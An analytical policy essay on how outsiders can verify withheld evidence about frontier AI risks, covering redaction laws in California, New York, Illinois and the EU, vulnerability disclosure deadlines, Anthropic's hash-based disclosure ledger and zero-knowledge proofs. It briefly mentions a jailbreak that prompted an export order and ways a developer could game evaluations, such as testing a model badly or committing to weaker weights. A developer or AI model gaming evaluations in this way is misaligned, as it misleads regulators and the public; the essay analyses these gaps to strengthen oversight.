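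A narrow scope can mislead the public even when every reviewer is honest. Both the Skipjack panel and the Hugging Face investigators stated their limits clearly, but a newspaper reader may remember only that independent experts examined the system. The people who invite reviewers can use this by choosing a question whose answer they already know. Officials in 1993 had good reason to expect outsiders to find Skipjack strong, and by NIST's later account they knew of a weakness in the access system. But they may have had the cipher reviewed first simply because it was finished, which is the reason the panel gave.

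It is hard to tell whether reviewers are free to dissent until they do. The Skipjack panel agreed with NSA on every point. It turned out to be right about the cipher's strength, but sceptics in 1993 could not know whether it would have reported a flaw, because it had no record of earlier reviews. METR and the National Research Council have each published conclusions that their hosts or sponsors would not have chosen, so a favourable report from either is better evidence than one from a panel with no such record.

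Embedded evaluators could build such a record quickly if they are allowed to publish objections without the company's permission. Much will also depend on who can dismiss them and whether they may see test results the company has not offered. An evaluator who spends a year inside a developer might discover that it ran a dangerous-capability test and left the result out of its system card. If the developer can end her contract at will, she has a reason to save her objections for the most serious cases, so the public should not take her silence as approval.

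## Publishing part of the evidence, or publishing it later

An agency or developer can publish some of the evidence, or promise to publish it once the danger has passed. Outsiders can then check part of the claim themselves, which they can't do when a cleared reviewer gives them only a conclusion. But they still depend on whoever chooses what to release.

### A laboratory trial with harmless stand-ins

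Publishing the details of a test can be dangerous even when publishing its design and result is not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

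Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks. The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference.

Hong and colleagues published the success criteria, the results for each task and their analysis code. They registered their main outcome before participants started work, and their statistical plan before they knew who was in which group. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the results and check that the researchers reported the main outcome they had registered. Outsiders can also see that the researchers lowered the amount of virus needed for success after the study ended, but before they knew which group had done better. If a developer made the same change in a secret test,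 nobody outside the company would know to ask about it.

The researchers could publish this much because they had designed the experiment to be safe. Participants produced a harmless virus that makes cells glow green and used a harmless strain of bacteria. The tasks were also biologically unconnected, so completing them all would not produce anything dangerous. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication and approved it. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that helped pay for the study.

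The paper lists the analysis plan and code among its released material, but not the participants' recorded conversations with the models. Those conversations might contain usable instructions or identify participants. Without them, outsiders cannot check the finding that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences.

Harmless stand-ins also make a test less realistic. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether a beginner could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project. Hacking tests have a similar limitation when they use flaws that software makers have already repaired, as ExploitBench does. Still, a developer that announces a biological danger could usually publish as much as Hong and colleagues did: who took part, what counted as success, and how many succeeded with and without the model.

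### Redaction with reasons

A blacked-out line shows only that something is missing, but if the author also states what kind of information was removed and why, readers can check whether the reason fits. For example, public safety is a plausible reason for removing laboratory instructions, but trade secrecy is a poor reason for removing the number of failed attempts, and a reader can object to it without knowing the number. Critics of the White House's confidential testing framework could make this kind of objection because the government's index gave the length of each withheld document and the grounds for withholding it.

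California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires such explanations. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. They must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack.

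A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A developer could therefore give a vague reason if a precise one would reveal the secret, much as American officials can when they classify a document.

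The duty has a larger gap because California requires only a summary of each assessment. Leaving an awkward result out of a summary is not redaction, so the developer does not have to explain the omission. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the main duties.

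New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law. Developers may redact on grounds listed in the act and must explain their redactions. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general read the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

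### A full text for some readers and a summary for the rest

Developers can avoid some of the problems of redaction through tiered disclosure, in which a regulator or auditor gets the complete document and the public gets a summary. The public still cannot check the hidden part, but a developer has more reason to write an honest summary if somebody with power over the developer can compare it with the full document.

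The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in requiring disclosure. A developer that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models by the time the model goes on sale (European Commission, 2025). The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and include all test results relevant to those risks. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If some of an American developer's test results were classified under US law, the AI Office might never see them.

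The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which prevents it from picking the most flattering examples. Five samples would have an 83 per cent chance of including at least one wrongly marked answer if the developer had marked 30 per cent of the answers wrongly, but only a 23 per cent chance if it had marked 5 per cent wrongly. The AI Office can, however, ask for more samples.

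The public gets much less. A developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the code's rule on public summaries does not require developers to give a reason for each removal. The code is also optional, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has had power to enforce the Act against them since 2 August 2026.

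Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

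The auditor may read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid note-taking. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules, not whether a model is safe. But those rules forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has grounds to compare a published summary with the full results.

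Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a short summary. Readers can see where a full report has been redacted, so the duty to give reasons is more useful here than for a summary the developer wrote itself. The act entitles the state's emergency agency and attorney general only to the redacted report, so a private auditor may know more than they do. But it also exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted copy that officials hold, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

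| Rules | What the public gets | Grounds for removing information | Who sees more | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws; reasons required | The state gets confidential summaries of risks from internal use | None required |
| New York, from January 2027 | Framework and other risk documents | Listed grounds; reasons required | The state gets confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | None required |
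| Illinois, framework and audit from January 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California; reasons required | The auditor sees unredacted documents | Yearly audit |
| EU code, optional | Summary of the model report, if needed to assess or reduce risks | Protection of safeguards and commercial information | The AI Office gets the full report, apart from redactions that national security law requires | Independent evaluators, or a justification for not using them |

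The entry on New York's quarterly summaries comes from PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation. All four sets of rules apply to companies that develop AI models, so they would not have required the Commerce Department to explain its export order against Anthropic's models.

### Publishing a flaw after its repair

Security researchers delay publishing dangerous information through a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder of a software flaw tells the maker privately and keeps quiet while the maker repairs it. The finder then publishes the details, so that users understand why they need the update and other specialists can check the claim. If the maker misses a deadline, the finder normally publishes anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has generally allowed 90 days. Without a deadline, a maker could put off the repair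 and leave its customers exposed for years.

With a deadline, outsiders also know when they can check the finder's claim. But Anthropic's 135-day limit for the flaws that Mythos Preview found begins only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so most of them still had no release date in November 2026. If the limit began at discovery, every finding would have a release date, but Anthropic might have to publish flaws before anyone had time to confirm or repair them. Anthropic could instead set a second, longer limit, counted from discovery, by which it must report the flaw, dismiss it as a false alarm, or explain the delay.

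Other evidence about AI models becomes safe to publish at different times, and some of it may never do so.

| Evidence | What would end the danger | What the holder could publish |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one program | A repair that most users have installed | The details, soon after the repair |
| A jailbreak | A safeguard that blocks it, if it does not also unlock other models | The technique, after trying it on other models |
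| Questions in a secret hacking test | A new test that replaces them | The old questions, unless they reveal unrepaired flaws |
| Intelligence about an attacker | The end of the operation, if the source is no longer at risk | A general account first and details later |
| A method for making a virus more dangerous | Nothing predictable | The design and result of the test, but not the method |

The jailbreak behind the June 2026 export order seems to have needed secrecy only until it was fixed. Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique and that other models could produce the same result anyway. If that is right, publishing most of Amazon's report after the fix would have helped attackers very little, and outsiders could have judged whether the evidence justified the order.

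Biological methods are different because human bodies can't be patched like software. A vaccine might protect people from one virus, but the same method might work on another. Publishing the method after ten years could be as dangerous as publishing it now, or more so if laboratory equipment had become cheaper.

### Dates for renewal

The holder of such evidence can still set a date for reviewing the secrecy. A sunset date goes further and ends a restriction automatically unless somebody renews it. Anyone who wants to keep a document secret must then justify the secrecy again, and may find that newspapers have printed the information or that only one paragraph is still dangerous.

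A sunset date can apply to the control as well as to its evidence. The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick in June 2026 had to ask him what would have to happen before he lifted the export order. If the order had been set to expire after 30 days unless he gave reasons for renewing it, he would have had to face that question by then.

The EU code uses a similar idea for risk assessments. A developer must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine its claim that a model's risks are acceptable. It must then update its report if one of these conditions occurs, and in most cases at least every six months for its most capable models. Developers could review their redactions on the same schedule. Renewal could become a habit, especially if the person who first chose secrecy also decides whether to continue it. A different official or an outside reviewer could decide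 instead, and the agency could publish how many secrets it renewed and how many it released.

A later check is also possible only if somebody has kept the document. California's redaction rule sets no release date and requires developers to keep the removed information for only five years. Illinois requires them to keep the full audit report for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards. The EU code requires detailed records of tests to be kept for at least ten years after a model goes on sale. Even ten years might be too short to settle a suspicion like the one about the tables in the Data Encryption Standard, since IBM's account of them came out after 17 years.

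### Harm from partial release

Facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a program has 10,000 files, one of which contains an unrepaired flaw. A developer announces that the flaw is in code that handles network messages, which leaves 500 files. A later interview reveals that the code is over 20 years old, which is true of a tenth of the program's files. A redaction notice mentions arithmetic on message lengths, which is also found in a tenth of the files. If these features are unrelated, only about five files fit all three descriptions, whereas each statement alone would have left at least 500. AISLE's experiments suggest that even a small model may recognise a flaw once someone points it to the right piece of code.

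Whoever approves a release therefore has to compare it with everything already public, including other companies' statements. A developer cannot see what its rivals are about to publish, so a regulator that receives full reports from every developer is better placed to notice a dangerous combination. This is an advantage of the EU's approach over one in which officials see only redacted texts.

Accurate summaries can also mislead. Somebody could truthfully report that Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI in completing the core tasks, or that participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The first summary might suggest that the models were useless and the second that they were dangerous. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did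 that the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. It also could not measure the effect of models released after the summer of 2025. Readers can see this only because the paper gives the numbers and dates.

Publishing only some of the evidence can mislead readers more than publishing none. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A test gives an alarming result for 60 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones, so after one alarming result the reader should raise their estimate to 40 per cent. But suppose the developer ran ten independent tests and published only an alarming result. Almost every dangerous model would produce at least one alarming result, but so would 65 per cent of harmless models. A reader who knows that there were ten tests, but not the other nine results, should put the chance of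 danger at only about 15 per cent. A reader who thinks there was only one test will put it at 40 per cent, which is less accurate than their original estimate of 10 per cent. A developer that wants to reassure people can mislead them in the same way by publishing only its mildest result.

Rules that require a summary of "the results" help only if outsiders know which tests the developer ran. California's law requires developers to summarise the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, so they can leave out tests they ran outside those frameworks. Developers could largely fix this problem by registering their tests in advance, as Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome. If a result was too dangerous to publish, developers could still name the test and explain why they withheld the result.

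## Cryptographic proof of evidence that stays hidden

A developer that keeps a document secret can still prove later that it has not changed the text. To do so, it first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code tied to that exact text. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a claim about evidence is true without revealing the evidence. Neither technique requires trusting a reviewer, but both work only for some kinds of evidence.

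### How a commitment works

The code comes from a hash function, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the text. Suppose a developer has tested a model on ten simulated attacks and wants to keep the score secret until it has built a safeguard.

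1. It writes the document: "The model completed 7 of 10 attacks."
2. It adds a long random string, which it also keeps secret.
3. It puts the text and the string through the hash function together and publishes the code.
4. Months later it publishes the text and the string, and anyone can recompute the code and compare.

A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn the document from the code. The random string keeps a short document like this one hidden. There are only 11 possible scores, so if the string were left out, an outsider could compute the codes for all 11 sentences and see which one matched.

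A commitment is binding if the developer cannot open it with a different document. To cheat, the developer would have to prepare two documents with the same code, one reporting seven successes and one reporting two, and later publish whichever one suited it. With a sound hash function that produces 224-bit codes, finding such a pair takes about 2^112 attempts, a number with 34 digits.

Because the code carries no date, it shows that a document existed on a certain day only if someone other than the developer can confirm that the code was public by then.

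### What Anthropic's hashes show

In their April 2026 article on Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues published at least 15 codes made with SHA-3, a standard hash function. Each code belongs to a report or a working exploit, and the affected software includes web browsers, Linux, FreeBSD and cryptography libraries. Carlini and colleagues do not mention random strings, but a full technical report is too long to guess word for word. They acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file "could be empty".

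When Anthropic opens one of these commitments, readers will therefore learn only that the text existed in April. Somebody still has to reproduce the flaw to confirm that it is real, and somebody who knows the software has to judge how serious it is. The hash also cannot show that the model found the flaw, because an employee could have found it and written the same report.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once the flaw's disclosure deadline had passed. A later, undated copy of the article on Anthropic's main website still shows at least seven hashes that have not been replaced. They cover four Linux exploits, two FreeBSD documents and a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines.

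Anthropic began a much larger list, its disclosure ledger, on 22 May. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, according to Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic does not say how many of them it has opened. The dashboard's lists of public advisories contain about 100 different findings, a little over 1 per cent of the ledger, but Anthropic may have opened other entries that have no advisory.

Anyone can download the sealed text of an opened entry and recompute its hash. Garrity, who has reviewed the ledger twice, found that its counts disagreed with the dashboard's, but he does not report recomputing any hashes.

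Even a perfect match can prove very little, depending on what Anthropic sealed. Four of the entries Anthropic has opened about wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, show how much the sealed texts differ: *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl*, *ANT-2026-0JRYQPCF · wolfssl/wolfssl*, *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl* and *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl*.

| Finding | Recorded commitment | Recorded opening | What the sealed text says about the flaw |
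|---|---|---|---|
| VV0PRKKV | 27 March | 21 May | Its general type |
| 0JRYQPCF | 5 April | 20 May | Its general type and a title cut off in mid-word |
| P23DVQM2 | 5 April | 20 May | Its general type and a title cut off in mid-word |
| 87DJGDRB | 17 May | 17 August | A full description, technical details and steps to reproduce it |

The sealed text for VV0PRKKV gives the project, the type of flaw (a "heap-buffer-overflow", in which a program goes past the end of a block of memory) and two severity ratings, but no title, location or description. The same web page has a long technical analysis, but Anthropic cannot have sealed it in March because it discusses a repair of 3 April and an advisory of 9 April. Somebody who knew of no flaw could have committed to "a memory flaw in wolfSSL" and waited for someone to find one. The better evidence for these findings comes from outside the ledger.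 For 0JRYQPCF, for instance, wolfSSL credited Anthropic and a security firm as the reporters in its repair.

The sealed text for 87DJGDRB is much more informative. It describes how one function, while reading a malformed certificate, passes too little data to a second function, which then reads past the end of that data. On 24 June, wolfSSL released a fix that adds a length check at exactly that point. A reader who had saved the hash in May would know that Anthropic had described the flaw before the fix revealed it.

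The commitment also fixed Claude's opinion of how serious this flaw was. Claude rated it high, while wolfSSL's maintainers rated it low. The hash doesn't show who was right, but it stops Anthropic from later lowering Claude's rating to improve the model's record.

The commitment dates need outside support, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed a hash or first listed it. The ledger went online on 22 May, after the recorded opening dates of three of its four entries. Unless Anthropic had published those three hashes somewhere else first, the public never had them before the text was revealed, so they prove nothing about March or April. Coopersmith's message of 23 May to a security mailing list independently confirms that the dashboard existed by then, but does not reproduce the hashes. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on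 Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noted in June that the ledger had no entry for the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April. Anthropic has since added one, but a hash that appears after the flaw is public cannot show that Anthropic knew of it earlier.

The ledger also lacks a separate random string, judging by the list of sealed fields in Anthropic's explanation. Each finding's identifier partly makes up for this, because Anthropic keeps it secret until it opens the entry. If the identifier's eight characters are random and each can take 32 values, there are about a trillion possibilities. The sealed text also records the time Anthropic created the entry, to the second. Testing one guess about a flaw described in little detail would therefore take someone who knew the day roughly 10^17 attempts, slightly more than the number of DES keys. A government could do that,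 though it would be expensive. Anthropic could easily make the search infeasible by adding a random string of 256 bits.

### Opening only the best findings

Suppose a developer claims that its model has found 100 serious flaws and publishes a hash of each finding. It later reveals ten of the findings, and all ten are real and serious. Because the developer chose which ten to reveal, the public would see the same result as long as at least ten findings were good. These ten findings therefore barely help the public distinguish a model that was right 100 times from one that was right ten times.

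The developer can repair this by letting an outsider choose at random after it has published all the hashes. It can't then replace the bad findings, because the commitments are binding, and it can't steer the choice towards the good ones. If 20 of the 100 findings are false, the chance that ten random openings reveal none of them is

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 per cent. Twenty openings reduce it to less than 1 per cent.

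| False findings among 100 | Chance that 10 random openings reveal none | Chance that 20 reveal none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 32% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 0.06% | Less than one in a million |

A small audit is therefore likely to expose a badly inflated claim, but passing one is only weak evidence of a very low error rate. The developer must also open every entry the outsider draws, with any refusal counted as a failure. Otherwise it could withhold embarrassing entries by claiming they were too dangerous to reveal.

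That rule is awkward for software flaws, because many of the entries drawn will describe flaws that are still unrepaired. Drawing only from repaired flaws would not help, because maintainers seldom repair a flaw that does not exist, so the draw would miss most false entries. The developer could instead reveal the drawn entries for repaired flaws to everybody and the other drawn entries to a cleared reviewer, who would check each one against its hash and test the flaw. The public would have to trust the reviewer's verdict, but would know that the developer had not selected what the reviewer saw.

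An audit of Anthropic's ledger would also have to include the entries Anthropic has withdrawn. In late August Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736, more than the 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic keeps the hash of a withdrawn entry on the list, so outsiders can count withdrawals, but the contents stay secret if Anthropic withdraws the entry before revealing them. Some withdrawals are harmless, such as when Anthropic edits an entry's details and seals them again, or when somebody else had already reported the flaw. A random sample of the withdrawn entries would show how many were withdrawn because the finding was wrong.

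A larger gap is that the ledger covers only findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It has 7,349 entries, but the model found 37,966 possible flaws, so even a perfect audit of the ledger would not show how often the model is wrong before people filter its results. Anthropic could measure this by committing to a hash of every possible flaw as soon as the model finds it. Computing 38,000 hashes takes a few seconds at most.

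Developers could also use cryptographic commitments to register dangerous-capability tests in advance without revealing what the tests are. Readers would then know how many results were missing, though somebody would still need to check that the developer ran no unregistered tests.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a commitment, outsiders can't check anything until it is opened, but a zero-knowledge proof convinces them that a claim about the evidence is true while the evidence is still secret.

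The usual illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ, without telling him which is which. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He shows them again and Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince Ben that the balls differ, but he still does not know which is red.

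Software can prove more useful statements in a similar way. The prover runs a program on a secret input and records each step. It then turns the record into a large set of equations that all hold only if every step followed correctly from the one before, and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy the equations without revealing those numbers. In most modern systems, a hash function replaces Ben as the source of unpredictable questions, so the prover can publish one file that anyone can check.

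### Proving that an exploit works

An exploit suits this method because it is an input that makes a program misbehave. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, built a system that proves knowledge of an exploit for programs on the MSP430, a small 16-bit processor used in simple devices. They tested it on puzzles from a hacking practice game. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) handled larger programs in *Cheesecloth*, producing proofs for known flaws in old versions of FFmpeg and OpenSSL, which are both widely used. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let attackers read a server's memory. FFmpeg is the video software in which Mythos Preview later found a 16-year-old flaw.

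Unlike Anthropic's hashes, such a proof shows that the flaw is real. A company that doubted a report could check the proof before anyone published the attack. The computation needed to produce the proof grows with the number of steps the program takes, so an exploit that chains several flaws across a browser and an operating system would be much harder to prove than one for a small device.

Readers still have to trust several things:

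- The equations must describe the program and the processor correctly, because a mistake there could let somebody prove a false claim.
- The statement must define "exploit" sensibly. A proof that a program writes outside its memory does not show that an attacker could take control of a computer with its usual defences switched on.
- The proof must not give too much away. *Cheesecloth* saves work by revealing some information about which parts of the program ran, and an attacker might use this to narrow the search.

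Attackers can learn from even a perfect proof that a particular program has a flaw worth looking for. The proof does not show who found the flaw, or whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

### Proving a model's test score

A developer can also prove what its model scored without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues describe a method in which the developer commits to the weights, then proves that a model with those weights gave the stated results on a public set of test questions.

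Cryptographic proofs take a lot of computing time for large models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, a test of 1,000 short questions would take up to ten days on one machine. The British AI Security Institute's simulated attacks are far longer, with a limit of 100 million tokens. If one proof covered 2,000 tokens, a single attempt at that limit would need 50,000 proofs and about 17 months of machine time. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, which would add to the time. A full proof would also have to cover the simulated network that the model was attacking.

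The assumptions that readers must still take on trust are a bigger problem than the cost. The proof applies to the weights the developer committed to, which might belong to an earlier, weaker version of the model. Customers could check this only if the developer also proved that its answers to them came from the same weights. The developer also chooses the instructions and the time limit, so it can test the model badly and still give a valid proof of the low score. If the questions are secret too, outsiders cannot judge whether they were hard enough. An independent institute could write and commit to the questions. Readers would then have to trust the institute about their difficulty, but not the developer about the score.

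### Which kinds of evidence fit

A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, and developers often do not make one. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in public documents from 12 AI model developers and judged only 21 per cent directly verifiable. Ambiguous wording and incomplete descriptions of the tests were among the main reasons the others were not. Cryptography cannot prove that a model gives "serious help" to an attacker until somebody defines serious help as a result that a computer can check.

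| Withheld evidence | What cryptography could show | What people would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired flaw | That the report existed on a date, or that an exploit works | Its severity in practice, and who found it |
| A model's test score | That a fixed model got this score on fixed questions | That the test was suitable and the model was the right version |
| A secret threshold for restricting models | That officials did not move it after seeing a result | That the threshold was sensible |
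| A count, such as the FBI's locked phones | That the list of records has not changed, so an inspector can sample it | The inspector, and the accuracy of each record |
| A report from a human source | That the report existed on a date | The source's honesty and access, and the officer's account |
| An expert's judgement | What the expert wrote before the decision | Whether the expert was right |

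The secret threshold is probably the easiest case for the US government. Officials could commit to the number that makes a model a "covered frontier model" before testing anything, and open the commitment when they replaced the threshold. Companies would then know that officials had not adjusted the threshold to catch a developer they disliked. The random string would be essential because the threshold may be a single number.

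Evidence from a human source is the hardest case, because a computer can rerun a program to check that an exploit works but cannot rerun a conversation between an agent and an official. An agency could commit cryptographically to the source's report and later prove that it had not rewritten the report after an attack, but this would not show that the source had told the truth.

Proving that somebody does not know something is also much harder. The NSA could have used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knew the secret number linking the two points in Dual_EC_DRBG, but not to show that it had never had such a number. To reassure outsiders, it would have had to choose the points by a public procedure that left it no room to plant a weakness. Developers face a similar limit when they claim that a model is safe. They can prove that the model failed a test of dangerous capabilities, but not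 that it would still have failed with better instructions.

The tables in the Data Encryption Standard would have been a good case for a commitment. IBM's designers said in 1994 that they had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, and readers had to take the date largely on trust. If IBM had left its design rules in a sealed envelope with a notary in 1977, it could have opened the envelope when other researchers published the method in 1990. Similarly, the Commerce Department could have published a separate hash of each part of its evidence with the export order of June 2026. Once Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, officials could have released the harmless parts, and the public could have checked that officials had that evidence when they acted.
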